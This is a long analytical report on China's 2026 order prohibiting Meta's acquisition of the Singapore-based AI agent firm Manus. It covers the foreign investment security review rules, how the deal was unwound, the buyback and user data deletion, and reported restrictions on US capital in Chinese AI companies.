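Meta did not specify in either statement which country's law it meant, or why it had not sought approval in China. It may have believed that buying a Singapore company required no Chinese filing, but it did not make that argument publicly. It also did not say it would resist the order. According to Wu and colleagues, the Wall Street Journal reported the next day that Meta was preparing to undo the purchase.

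## How Chinese law reached a company based in Singapore

Meta's claim to have complied with the law depends on whether buying a Singapore company counted as foreign investment in China. If it did, the parties probably had to ask the NDRC's review office for clearance before closing the deal; otherwise, the office had no authority under its own rules to cancel it. The NDRC has never explained its position. *Merger Control 2026* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests only that the concern "may be" the transfer of critical technology and data to a foreign company. The foreign ministry referred questions to "the competent Chinese authorities" (Zhao, 2026, *China's Foreign Ministry replies on Manus case*). Every account of how the law applied to Manus, including those in Chinese state media, is therefore an inference.

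### The review procedure

Article 35 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Foreign Investment* (2019) establishes a security review for foreign investment that "affects or may affect" national security, but it contains no procedure. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) set out the procedure in the 23-article *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (Security Review Measures), issued in December 2020 and effective from 18 January 2021.

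China had reviewed foreign takeovers for security since 2011, officials noted in a Q&A released with the Measures. *Comprehensive guide to China's Dec. 19 foreign investment security review Rules*, an annotated translation by the newsletter Pekingnology, quotes them as promising to review investments precisely and to keep the system from spreading beyond real security concerns. They also denied that the system was protectionist.

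Under Article 4, the foreign investor or the relevant party in China must file before any investment in the arms industry or its suppliers, or near military sites. Investments in many other "important" sectors, including information technology, internet services, financial services and "key technologies", require a filing only if they bear on national security and give the foreign investor actual control.

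An investor has actual control of a company if it owns at least half of the shares, or if a smaller stake gives it enough votes to strongly influence board or shareholder decisions. It also has actual control if some other arrangement gives it strong influence over the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. A fund with 20% of the shares might therefore have to file if its contract let it block senior appointments. Pekingnology notes that the Measures set no minimum deal size.

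Translations differ on a stake of exactly half. UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, a United Nations collection of investment laws, has "more than 50%", while the law firm Baker McKenzie's translation has "not less than 50%". Baker McKenzie's is the better reading, because the next item on the list covers stakes of "less than 50%" and an equal joint venture would otherwise fit neither item.

Article 5 lets the parties consult the office before they file. The filing must include the investment plan and an explanation of whether the investment affects national security. The office then decides in up to three stages.

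| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Initial screening | 15 working days from a complete filing | No review needed, or a general review |
| General review | 30 working days | Clearance, or a special review |
| Special review | 60 working days, which the office may extend | Clearance, clearance with conditions, or prohibition |

A case that goes through all three stages can take 105 working days, about five months, without an extension. Morgan Lewis gives a maximum of about 150 working days for the general and special reviews, including a 60-day extension, but the Measures don't limit how long an extension can last. Time the parties spend gathering extra documents doesn't count, and the review period starts over if they change their plan. They may not close the deal while they wait, and the review ends if they withdraw the deal.

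The office can attach conditions only if they would remove the effect on national security and the parties accept them in writing. If it prohibits an investment that the parties have already made, Article 12 requires them to dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the investment. Article 13 makes the office responsible for enforcement, together with other government departments and local governments.

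A buyer that loses cannot appeal. Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions "made in accordance with law" final. Chambers reads this as excluding both a lawsuit and administrative reconsideration, in which a government body re-examines a decision. Investors can use both remedies against ordinary administrative acts under Article 26 of the same law. Neither the law nor the Measures name anyone who could hear a claim that a security review decision was not made in accordance with law, so a buyer has to make its case before the office decides.

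### Whether the sector and control tests fit Manus

The Measures do not name AI agents, but Shen Ziying, a partner at the law firm JT&N who specialises in these reviews, had no doubt that Manus was in a listed sector. Shen told Yuyuan Tantian that general-purpose agents fall under both the important information technology and key technologies categories, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*. O'Melveny also says that the list's deliberately broad terms have come to cover AI and digital platforms in recent years.

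It is less clear why Manus in particular mattered to national security. Manus relied on other companies' models, and agents from American companies had similar abilities. But the Measures define neither "important" nor "key", and their list of sectors ends with "other important sectors". This wording lets the review office decide what the list covers, and Meta would have struggled to show that an AI company worth at least $2 billion was outside it.

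Meta bought the whole business, but the control test is still not simple to apply, because Article 4 concerns control of "the invested enterprise" and Manus consisted of several enterprises. Meta certainly gained control of the Singapore company. If it did so by buying the group's Cayman parent, it probably also gained control of Red Butterfly, but perhaps not of Beijing Butterfly Effect, in which Xiao Hong had held shares personally. So the enterprise that Meta most clearly controlled was outside China, and the companies inside China had lost most of their staff and business.

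### Buying a Chinese business "indirectly"

Article 2 of both the Foreign Investment Law and the Measures defines foreign investment as activity that foreign investors conduct "directly or indirectly" in the territory of China. Both list buying shares in a Chinese enterprise as an example. The Singapore company was not a Chinese enterprise, so the case for reviewing the deal depends heavily on the word "indirectly".

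The narrowest reading of "indirectly" covers the purchase of an offshore parent that owns a company in China. Otherwise, foreign buyers could avoid the review in most takeovers of Chinese start-ups.

On this reading, the NDRC needed only to show that the group still included a mainland company when Meta bought it. That would fit the report that NDRC officials questioned the founders in March about Manus's companies in mainland China. Trivium China also suggested that the Chinese government might rely on a remaining presence there. By December 2025, though, little of the business was left in Beijing. Buying what remained could justify a review, but it is a weak basis for cancelling the purchase of a company whose employees all worked abroad.

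Morgan Lewis writes that the original Chinese company had been dissolved before the sale. If every Chinese company in the group had been dissolved, the narrow reading would fail and the NDRC would have had to rely on where the technology came from. But Beijing Butterfly Effect was still on the company register in January 2026, so the NDRC could have relied on either the technology's origin or a Chinese company that still existed. Morgan Lewis's conclusion that the decision established "origin over domicile" as a principle is therefore too strong.

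State media favoured the broader reading, known as look-through review. According to Geopolitechs, Yuyuan Tantian said this means that a sale through a Singapore company still counts as foreign investment if the core technology, talent and data originated in China and the deal risks moving critical capabilities abroad. The Measures contain no such test and do not mention the origin of technology or staff. In CTILS, Shen and two JT&N colleagues justify the test on the grounds that security reviews around the world generally look at the substance of a deal over its form.

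Chambers, written from the viewpoint of a Chinese disputes lawyer, offers the most careful version of the argument. It argues that China has a territorial connection to Manus because development began there, and that this connection survived the company's move because the product, the technology and much of the team stayed the same. Meta's purchase then triggered the review by putting the whole business under the ultimate control of an American company. On this view, China's authority came from what had happened in China earlier, so it did not have to prove that it had authority over the sale of Singapore shares alone. Chambers states that this is a reconstruction, and that the NDRC has not identified the legal step connecting Manus's Chinese origins to the foreign investment rules.

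The order's use of the word "project" is weak evidence that the office used look-through review. O'Melveny and Chambers both took the word as a sign that the NDRC was looking past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. But in the Chinese text of their 2020 questions and answers, which Pekingnology reproduces, officials use 项目, the usual word for "projects", for the investments that companies file for review. Xinhua's English version of the order also uses "project" to mean a deal.

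### The transfer abroad and the sale

Trivium China raised the most direct objection to the order: the Measures cover investment within Chinese territory, and Manus had moved to Singapore before Meta bought it. The text strongly supports this objection, because "indirectly" describes how a foreigner invests, and the investment activity must still take place in China. Investing in a Beijing company through a chain of other companies meets that condition, but it isn't obvious that buying a business that has left Beijing does.

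The JT&N lawyers reply that the transfer of staff and technology out of China and the later sale to Meta were parts of a single arrangement. Considered separately, the transfer is a reorganisation among companies that the same founders controlled, and the sale is a deal between two foreign companies. But the two steps together passed a Chinese business to a foreign buyer, just as a sale in Beijing would have done. The lawyers argue that the founders' control of both sides of the transfer therefore makes no difference.

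Regulators have a good practical reason to treat the move and the sale together. If a company could escape review by moving a few months before a sale, founders who expected trouble would move first. Geopolitechs reports that Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under MOFCOM, said on state television that other companies might copy Manus if regulators let the sale go ahead. Morgan Lewis also thinks the authorities wanted to avoid leaving a model for others to follow. This explains why regulators would want the power to review such sales, but it doesn't prove that Article 2 gives it to them.

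The reply also assumes that the move and the sale were linked, but the public evidence for this is weak. The founders reportedly left China about seven months before the sale, and Manus was negotiating a new funding round just before Meta's offer, which would be surprising if the company had moved in order to sell itself. Pressure from American investors and access to American models explain the move better. The JT&N lawyers partly avoid this problem by judging the "overall effect" of the steps, which does not require the founders to have planned a sale from the start.

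An effects test has no clear limit. A company might be sold five years after leaving China, with a new product and mostly new engineers, and still owe its success to work that its founders did in Beijing. Its buyer could not tell from the Measures whether to file. Chambers acknowledges that nobody can say in advance how strong the connection to China must be. Trivium China therefore thought that Beijing's choice of theory would matter a great deal to other start-ups that had moved abroad. It also mentioned a theory that the technology should never have left China, so China never lost jurisdiction. To rely on that theory, the authorities would presumably have to show that the transfer was illegal, and they have published no such finding.

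Several of the seemingly separate explanations that make the single-arrangement argument may come from one law firm. Shen gave the interview to Yuyuan Tantian and also co-wrote the JT&N article. On the day of the order, the state broadcaster CCTV quoted an unnamed "well-known industry lawyer" who made the same argument in very similar terms and also mentioned the non-core operations that remained in China. State media's publication of these explanations suggests that the authorities were comfortable with the reasoning, but it does not show that the NDRC reasoned the same way.

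Governments sometimes block deals between foreign companies. Chambers gives the example of General Electric and Honeywell, two American companies whose merger the European Commission prohibited in 2001, although US authorities had been willing to allow it with limited divestitures. European law applied because the companies had a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion and each had sales of more than €250 million in the European Community. Those thresholds were public, and the companies were doing business in Europe at the time. In the Manus case, China could cite the loss of technology and people, but hardly any effect on Chinese customers, since the company had almost none.

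Singapore's government did not complain about China's reach, although it had the most obvious reason to. On 6 July 2026 Chee Hong Tat, Singapore's national development minister, said that China's intervention had broken no Singapore law, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). Chee added that a technology company's home government decides, on national security grounds, whether the company may leave. His statement makes it harder to present the order as an attack on Singapore's authority, but it does not settle whether the Measures covered the purchase, which is a question of Chinese law. Chee's position also treats China as still Manus's home country, although the founders had tried hard to end that connection.

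### What follows when nobody files

If the purchase needed clearance, the parties had a duty to file, and Shen said that neither Meta nor Manus had done so. Under Article 16 of the Measures, the office must first order parties that haven't filed to do so by a deadline, and can order them to dispose of the shares or assets only if they refuse. The JT&N article instead presents the two orders as alternatives.

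No source reports that the NDRC ordered Meta or Manus to file, or that either company refused. The order of 27 April looks more like the result of a full review than a response to a refusal to file. The office "prohibited" the investment, which Article 9 allows at the end of a special review, and Article 12 then requires the parties to undo it. Under Article 16, the office would have ordered a disposal without needing to prohibit the investment. Chambers also places the order under Articles 9 and 12. This is consistent with Zhou Mi's statement that regulators had investigated, collected evidence and consulted the parties involved.

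Articles 7 to 12 all deal with investments that the parties have declared, so on a strict reading the office could prohibit the deal only after receiving a filing, even a late one. Meta or Manus may have filed privately during the inquiry, or the office may have treated its own investigation as enough. The published order does not mention a filing or set the time limit that Article 12 requires for undoing a completed deal.

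Under the last paragraph of Article 4, the office can demand a filing only for military-related investments and those that give a foreigner actual control in a listed sector. Article 4 doesn't let it demand one from someone who takes a minor stake in a software company and gains no real influence over it. O'Melveny describes the power too broadly, as covering any deal that the parties did not notify. Pekingnology's English version mistakenly places the power "outside" the range of listed investments, although the Chinese text beside it has "within".

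The Measures contain no fines. A party that fails to file gets a negative entry in the national credit information system, which can lead several agencies to impose penalties together. Trivium China questioned how much this could achieve against two companies based outside China. Morgan Lewis said the state's leverage depends on the parties' remaining ties to China, such as a buyer's suppliers and revenue there or the founders' families. In this case the ties were strong, because Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao were reportedly in China and unable to leave.

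### The risks that Chinese experts named

Shen told Yuyuan Tantian that reviewers would consider technology, talent and data. They would ask whether the algorithms and models were critical, and what might happen if foreigners controlled them. They would ask whether the core team had worked mainly in China and would take technical abilities with it. They would also ask where the training data came from and whether stored user data included sensitive information from China. Shen was describing how such reviews work in practice and did not claim to have seen the office's findings.

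The talent risk is the easiest to connect to known facts, because Manus had moved its core technical staff to Singapore. Xu Shan, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, also stressed this risk, saying that a major international company was absorbing the whole core team and that core algorithm work had become concentrated in Singapore. Xu said Meta's purchase would in effect transfer the technology and the team abroad. But both had largely left China months earlier, so although the purchase changed who controlled them, cancelling it would not bring the engineers back.

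Zhou Mi described Manus as an "orchestrator" of other models, which makes the security risk harder to assess. A way to coordinate other companies' models can be commercially valuable without being critical to national security. None of the experts explained what the United States could do with Manus that it could not do with American agents.

The argument based on data is even weaker. Zhou, the JunHe lawyer, writes that Manus reportedly depended on large amounts of data connected to China, but cites no evidence. Manus has not disclosed where it got the data it used to adapt Alibaba's Qwen models, but it had few users in mainland China whose information Meta could have obtained.

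Other commentary focused more on the route Manus had taken than on specific risks. Yuyuan Tantian objected that the company had grown on Chinese resources, presented itself as Singaporean under American influence and then tried to sell itself to a foreign giant. CCTV called this "round-tripping-style globalization". Chambers openly describes the order as protection for China's AI industry and a warning to teams that use the country's data, inexpensive engineers and cheap electricity before selling abroad. Zhou likewise thinks the authorities feared that the sale would strengthen the United States in AI and weaken China's position.

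Those motives may well explain the decision better than any data risk. They are hard to reconcile with the officials' statement in 2020 that the review was not protectionism, unless national security includes keeping promising companies in Chinese hands. The Measures do not define national security, so they do not rule out such a broad meaning.

### Why the other laws dropped out of view

According to Xinhua, MOFCOM mentioned other rules at a briefing in January, but no agency has announced whether Meta or Manus broke any of them. Chambers therefore treats the security review rules as the only law that China has publicly applied to the deal.

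China's export rules are a poor fit for Manus, whose agent plans tasks for mostly foreign customers. Morgan Lewis found no specific entry for AI agents, large language models or generative AI in China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, even after its July 2025 update. Lawyers most often cite item 086501X, on information processing, which regulators extended in 2020 to algorithms that recommend content to users. According to Chambers, the item also includes speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces, but only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or China's minority languages.

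Zhou still puts export control first among the authorities' likely concerns, but only if the technology belongs to a controlled category. Even a strong export case would not have given regulators the result they wanted, because export controls cannot be used to reverse a change of ownership, according to both O'Melveny and Morgan Lewis. Violating the controls can bring criminal liability, however, and Trivium China thought Beijing might combine them with the investment review if it wanted to send a stronger message.

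Data law had a similar limit. According to Chambers, it becomes relevant if "important data" leaves the country or if personal information from inside China is involved. It regulates what happens to the data and gives the authorities no power over who owns the company. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which handles security assessments of data exports, has announced no findings about Manus.

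A case under the overseas investment rules would have required an investment from Beijing in the Singapore company. The corporate records show none, though a transfer of software rights might still count as one. Geopolitechs noted in January that the NDRC leads the review of overseas investment, so the same commission could have pursued this question without MOFCOM taking the lead.

China might have been able to stop the purchase under competition law. Its market regulator can review deals below the usual size thresholds if it has evidence that they harm competition. O'Melveny points out that such a review is slow and that the regulator would have had to publish a reasoned decision. The NDRC avoided the delay and the published decision by using the security review instead.

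Yuyuan Tantian explained the choice on more principled grounds, saying that export and data rules each deal with one element of a transaction, while the security review assesses the whole. That is a fair description of the law, but the choice may also have been practical, because only the security review combined a broad test with the power to undo the deal. The agencies may have dropped their other inquiries once the order made them unnecessary, or kept them open as a threat. They have not said which, and their silence does not show that Manus complied with the other rules.

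### Whether this was the first prohibition

Lawyers and consultants agree that the order was a first but differ on what kind. Zhou calls it "likely the first publicly reported prohibition" of a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the Measures. O'Melveny says China had never before used the Measures to order the undoing of a completed deal. Withers makes the broadest claim, that this was the first time China publicly blocked any foreign acquisition on economic security grounds. Trivium China says Beijing had never publicly used the mechanism before. *China Prohibits Foreign Acquisition of Manus Project* (Zhang, 2026) calls the order the strictest ruling since the Measures took effect.

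These claims cover only public prohibitions. The Measures require the office to notify the parties of its decisions in writing, but not to publish them. A buyer that expects a prohibition can also withdraw, which ends the review before one is issued. The office may therefore have stopped other deals since 2021 without outsiders learning of it. None of these accounts mentions an earlier published prohibition under the Measures, so the order was probably the first published one in any sector.

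China had resisted foreign takeovers before the Measures existed. Zhou sees the same regulatory instinct in its responses to Coca-Cola's bid for the juice maker Huiyuan and the private equity firm Carlyle's bid for the machinery maker Xugong. Those companies operated in China, whereas Manus had already moved its headquarters and core team abroad when the NDRC cancelled Meta's purchase.

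## How Meta and Manus were separated

The order of 27 April set no public deadline, and Meta and Manus took just over four months to carry it out. Meta cut the links between the two companies' systems at the start of June, while Manus's founders and former shareholders looked for money to buy the company back. Manus deleted some of its users' data in late August. On 1 September Manus announced that it had formally resumed independent operations, with its founders still in charge. Meta did not contest the order, according to *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026).

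### Systems and staff

Meta had planned to absorb Manus almost completely. Xiao Hong was to become a Meta vice president, and about 100 employees were to join the Singapore branch of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's advanced AI unit, according to 智东西's *重磅！Manus官宣脱离Meta独立，真能重回原样吗？* (2026). The products were also becoming linked. Meta's help page *Manage your Manus AI connection in Accounts Centre* explains that if people joined Manus with a Facebook account, Meta would share information from their Meta account settings with Manus to personalise the service. Meta employees also used Manus for internal projects.

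Meta put up a data firewall at the start of June, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg story. Manus staff lost access to Meta's internal data systems, and Meta employees could no longer use Manus for internal work. In a memo that Bloomberg saw, Meta told staff to move their existing Manus projects onto Meta's own systems and not to start new ones.

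The memo described this as "sunsetting" Manus, but Meta was only ending its own use of the product, and the public service stayed open. Manus was still describing the separation as under way in August, so China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition* (2026) is too early in dating the end of Meta's ties with Manus to June. The firewall stopped the two companies from exchanging more information while they waited for a change of ownership.

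Much less is known about the staff. The founders went back to running an independent company, so any role Xiao had at Meta presumably ended. Neither Manus's announcements nor the press accounts of the separation mention how many of the roughly 100 employees returned, or whether any stayed with Meta. The published order applies to the parties to the deal, and it is not clear that these include an engineer who preferred to stay at Meta. The accounts also do not mention whether or when Xiao and Ji Yichao became free to leave China.

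### The buyback

Meta had bought all of Manus, so someone had to buy it back. In June, Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to do so, Stan reported. The Information reported the same month that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could later list in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

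By July the buyers had become a group of earlier shareholders. In *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder*, Dina (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG were negotiating to repurchase Manus at the $2 billion valuation Meta had agreed to pay. Tencent would hold the largest stake, but as a minority shareholder it would not control the company on its own. New investors could still join, and some former backers were expected to stay out. Tencent already knew Xiao well, having also invested in his previous business.

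The June and July figures may both be right because they measure different things. The founders hoped to raise $1 billion, while $2 billion was a value for the whole company. The founders had presumably sold their own shares to Meta in December. If they returned Meta's payment in exchange for those shares, outside investors would have to pay only for the rest. No report describes the mechanics, so this explanation is a guess.

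Neither Manus's announcements of 11 August and 1 September nor reports of its later funding round give the buyback's final price, its closing date or a list of shareholders. By mid-September, Manus had declared itself independent and 凤凰网科技's *消息称Manus即将完成5亿美元融资，估值40亿美元* (2026) listed Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund as its existing investors, so the buyback had probably closed by then.

A price of $2 billion would have been very favourable to the buyers, because Manus had grown quickly under Meta. The Information put its annualised revenue at about $500 million in June, compared with $100 million at the time of the purchase. 智东西 reported that the Financial Times's sources put the figure at $400 million to $500 million in July. The buyers would have paid the December price for a business with at least four times the revenue. Meta had little leverage to ask for more, since it had to sell and the Chinese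 authorities had just prohibited a foreign acquisition. It might have recovered what it spent at that price, but if it paid closer to $3 billion, the top of the press estimates, it would have taken a heavy loss.

### Benchmark's stake

Benchmark, the American firm that led Manus's $75 million round in 2025, did not plan to take part in the buyback, according to a Financial Times report cited by 智东西. Bloomberg's sources said in January that Manus's backers had received their money from the sale. Meta's price was at least four times the valuation at which Benchmark had invested, so the firm probably made a large profit within eight months.

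The reports mention no repayment by Benchmark. The most likely outcome is that it kept the proceeds and that the new owners, rather than the former ones, compensated Meta. Benchmark was not among the investors that Manus named in October. But neither company has published the terms of Benchmark's exit, so a small remaining stake can't be ruled out.

If Benchmark did leave, the separation did not restore Manus's ownership to what it was in December 2025. The Security Review Measures require the parties to restore the situation that existed before the prohibited investment. Read literally, this would have meant giving Benchmark, an American fund, its shares back. The NDRC has not explained how it applied the requirement. It may have cared only that Meta gave up the company, and it had little reason to insist that a US investor return.

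### The deletion of user data

Most users learned about the separation from Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026), published on 11 August. Manus said it would delete data that "certain users" had generated since 29 December 2025, the day Meta acquired the company. These users could save their data first and restore it afterwards. Everyone else could keep using Manus as normal.

Whether an account was affected depended on its region. Manus did not publish a list of affected regions but told users individually, in the app and by email. It gave the backup deadline in US Eastern and Central European time, which weakly suggests that American and European users were among those affected. Stanciuc noted that Manus had not disclosed how many users or how much data the deletion involved.

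Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026), a set of help pages, divides the affected personal accounts into types A, B and C. Types A and B differ only in when the user's paid subscription began, which determined refunds and credits. The deletion worked in two ways.

| Account | What Manus deleted | What the user needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Types A and B: opened before 29 December 2025, with user details unchanged since | Tasks created or updated since that date, and links to outside services | A backup of the tasks |
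| Type C: opened on or after 29 December 2025, or with an email address or other user details changed since then | The whole account, including all tasks and subscriptions | A backup of the account, then a backup of the tasks |

Under these rules, users could lose some work from before Meta's purchase. Someone who started a research project in November 2025 and added to it in January would lose the project, because Manus counted updated tasks as new ones. A user who had joined in March 2025 but changed email address in February 2026 would lose the entire account. Whether a team kept its workspace depended on its owner's account type, so a team with a type C owner could lose its workspace even if all the other members had joined earlier.

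#### Backing up

The backup period lasted less than 12 days, from 11 August until 7:59 a.m. Singapore time on 23 August, which was the evening of 22 August in New York. Some press reports misstated the deadline in ways that could have caused readers to lose their work. Stanciuc reported that users had until 24 August, after the deletion had begun. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) said they could back up on 23 August, but only the first eight hours of that day were available.

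The backup instructions in Manus' *Service Change Overview* describe two encrypted backups. A type C user, whose account would disappear, could prove their identity with the account backup, which was no larger than 10 megabytes. The task backup contained the user's tasks and the websites, slides and other files that Manus had made. It could run to tens of gigabytes, so Manus split it into packages of up to four gigabytes. Each backup included only the data that existed when the user made it, so anyone who kept working had to make another before the deadline.

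Manus automatically emailed the account file to type C users who had not made one in time, but it did not save their tasks. Only a team's owner could back up the team's data. Other members could export a readable copy, but Manus could not restore anything from it. People who logged in only through Facebook had to add another login method before they could start, because Facebook login was ending with the separation.

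Manus stopped charging affected users during the backup period. It cancelled subscriptions they had started since the acquisition, paid partial refunds and gave them free access at the same level until the deletion began.

#### Restoring

Affected users had no access to Manus for two days. From 8 a.m. on 25 August they could upload their files through a restoration page. Manus' *Service Change Overview* warns that each user could complete the process only once, so an outdated or incomplete backup could cause permanent data loss. Websites that affected users had published with Manus went offline on 23 August and stayed offline until their owners restored the data. Users also had to manually re-enable their connections to outside services. Manus set no deadline for restoring data and was still reminding users to do so on 1 September.

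#### Why Manus deleted data that users could put back

Manus attributed the deletion to its separation from Meta and to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", and said there had been no data breach. It did not name the jurisdictions or the laws. 智东西 connects the arrangements to the restoration requirement in the Security Review Measures.

That rule explains why the companies had to separate, but it doesn't explain the deletion well. Manus was still unavailable in mainland China in August, and a Chinese demand to remove everything from the Meta period would not obviously spare users in some regions. It also would not make sense to let the same data return two days later. Privacy or data transfer laws in the users' own countries explain the deletion better. Meta was responsible for the information users gave Manus while it owned the service, and the separation would have passed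 that information to a company with mostly Chinese shareholders. Users who upload a backup choose to give their data to the new company. Manus has not confirmed this explanation, but it told users that it stores data in the United States and Singapore.

### New money and a return to China

On 8 October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million. The private equity firm Boyu Capital and the investment firm IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part. All five have Chinese roots, and the announcement named no American investor.

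The widely reported valuation of $4 billion is less certain than the sum raised. Bloomberg reported it on 17 September, citing unnamed sources who said that talks were continuing and the terms could still change, according to 凤凰网科技. Manus did not disclose a valuation when the round closed. Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, describes the figure as what Bloomberg had expected. At $4 billion, $500 million would have bought 12.5% of the company if the valuation included the new money, or about 11% if it did not.

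If both reported valuations are right, the shareholders who bought Manus back in the summer doubled their money on paper within a few months. The price was still modest for a company growing so fast. Meta had paid at least 16 times Manus's yearly revenue, whereas the new $4 billion valuation was about eight times the $500 million reported in June. Competition may partly explain this. 智东西 pointed out that the large model developers had begun building agents into their own products, leaving less room for start-ups like Manus. OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, had also drawn attention away from Manus, and OpenAI had hired its creator.

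Manus released version 2.0 of its agent a few days before the funding announcement. According to Deutscher, the update has a new harness, the software that controls how the underlying models behave. Manus said the new harness cut the amount of text the models process by 23.2% on some tasks and made the agent more than 28% faster. The agent can also generate video clips and games. Deutscher lists Cloud Computer, which runs programs and websites while the user's machine is off, among the new features, but Manus was already refunding subscriptions to it in August. An assistant called Cue gives agents their own phone numbers, email accounts and digital wallets, with spending limits that the user sets.

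When Meta bought Manus, it promised that Manus would end its operations in China. China Money Network reported that Manus now plans to hire both in China and abroad.

Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, the original company from 2022, has also reappeared. *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可杨, 2026) calls it Manus's parent company and reports that it announced the funding round on its WeChat account. This suggests the company survived the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta. It may also mean that the owners have begun placing the group under a mainland company, as the reported joint venture plan would require. But the name on a WeChat account does not prove ownership, and Reuters called the parent only "Butterfly Effect", a name that several of the group's companies share.

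Manus has not announced that it is moving its headquarters. The Financial Times reported in the summer that the company would stay in Singapore after the buyback and would have to restructure before listing in Hong Kong. A source told Reuters in October that Manus would not begin the listing process before 2027. Manus still aims its product at foreign customers, and 可杨 describes version 2.0 as a release for overseas users.

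### What the companies could not give back

Stored data is harder to separate than shares, which can return to earlier owners, or account access, which a company can cut off within minutes. Deleting one copy of the data does not remove others. Manus's help pages cover data in Manus accounts but not information that Meta may have copied into its own systems. Before the two companies separated, Meta had told its employees to move their Manus projects to those systems, so that work stayed at Meta.

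Knowledge is even harder to return. Meta's engineers could work with the Manus team for about five months before the firewall was in place. Much of Manus's value lay in its methods for coordinating other companies' models. An engineer who understands such a method can write new code that does the same thing, even if the original files are deleted.

After the deal failed, Meta put more effort into its own agents and released an app called Muse, according to Deutscher. No published evidence shows that Muse uses Manus's code or methods. Meta could have built an agent without Manus, so Muse is little evidence of what Meta learned from the company. Checking would require access to both companies' code and to records of who worked on Muse.

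In January 2026, soon after the purchase, Manus launched a feature for building and publishing mobile apps, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. When Manus left Meta, it kept that feature and had far more revenue than before the purchase. Its staff had also seen how one of its largest competitors worked. Meta's reach may have helped Manus grow, but the published revenue figures don't show how much of the growth came from that and how much from wider demand for agents.

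A buyer and seller can deal with some of this by contract, for example by agreeing to delete source code, let an outside expert inspect their systems, or keep certain engineers off competing products for a time. Meta and Manus may have done so, but they have not published a separation agreement. The state newspaper China Daily called the case "a rare unwinding" of a cross-border technology deal, but its August report includes no statement from the NDRC on whether the companies had complied or what Meta was required to do with the code.

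## How the approval requirement for US capital works

The order of 27 April undid a purchase that Meta had already paid for. Under the instructions that Bloomberg reported three days earlier, a Chinese company has to refuse American investment before any money moves if it doesn't have government approval. The instructions also cover much smaller stakes than Meta's purchase of all of Manus. An American fund that wants 1% of Moonshot would apparently need the government's permission.

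### What regulators asked of each company

Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies told companies to reject capital "of US origin" in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. A company therefore could not take the money and report it afterwards, or treat an official's silence as consent.

The instructions to Moonshot and StepFun concerned new investment. In a funding round, a company issues new shares and uses the investor's money to pay for staff and computing. The limits on ByteDance concern secondary share sales, in which an employee or early investor sells existing shares and the company receives nothing. Bloomberg doubted that ByteDance would need more outside money, so a rule covering only funding rounds would have had little effect on it.

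| Company | Investment affected | Position on 24 April | Bloomberg's sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | New shares in funding rounds | Had received guidance from the NDRC | One person |
| StepFun | New shares in funding rounds | Had received similar instructions | Another person |
| ByteDance | Secondary sales to US investors | Regulators had decided on limits | Several people for the decision, one for the detail about secondary sales |

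In a secondary sale, existing shareholders sell their shares, but private companies often keep a right to approve the transfer. Regulators did not want ByteDance to approve sales to US investors without the government's permission, so the limit would work through the company's veto. American funds could keep the ByteDance shares they already had, but anyone who wanted to sell would have fewer possible buyers.

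Sultan and Lamba corrected their Reuters summary on whether regulators had told ByteDance about the limits or only decided on them. Quartz wrote that regulators had told the company, and The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money* groups ByteDance with the two start-ups. The difference matters more than it would for a published rule, which binds everyone from the day it takes effect, because ByteDance could not follow an instruction it had not received. It is unclear whether regulators ever gave it one.

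All these accounts rely on Bloomberg, so they do not corroborate it. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* noted on the same day that no Chinese official had confirmed the story. Bloomberg wrote that regulators "plan to restrict" technology firms and also that they "have told" some of them to refuse US money. Both can be true if the agencies had started with a few companies and meant to extend the restriction to others. Bloomberg's sources gave specific details about who had heard what, and the NDRC was already leading the inquiry into Manus, so the guidance probably exists, though its exact wording is much less certain.

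### Why companies follow an unpublished instruction

Chinese businesspeople often call this kind of informal guidance "window guidance". An agency can give it quickly, limit it to the companies it worries about and drop it without an announcement. The agency also does not have to defend a rule in public.

No published law clearly requires what the regulators reportedly asked for. A fund with 1% of an AI developer and no special rights would not have the actual control that triggers a filing under the Security Review Measures. The Measures also treat all foreign investors the same, whereas the guidance singles out Americans. Article 40 of the Foreign Investment Law, which allows China to take corresponding measures against a country that discriminates against it in investment, might justify treating Americans differently, but no agency has cited it.

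Both start-ups nevertheless had strong reasons to comply, above all because they wanted to list in Hong Kong. Chinese regulators treat a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one in practice, as Fortune (2026) explained, so it needs approval from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). On 21 April, three days before Bloomberg's story, Caixin Global (2026) reported that both companies were weighing whether to keep their offshore structures while CSRC approval was uncertain.

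The grounds for blocking a listing are broad. According to Han Kun's *境外上市备案新时代系列（九）* (2023), a law firm's guide to that year's overseas listing rules, Article 8 bars listings in five situations. The first is when a law or "relevant state provisions" prohibit the company from raising money this way. The CSRC's guidelines extend this to restrictions in industrial policy and sector regulation, and to companies that the state classes as seriously dishonest. Banks and other advisers that help with a barred listing are also liable, which gives them reason to recommend caution.

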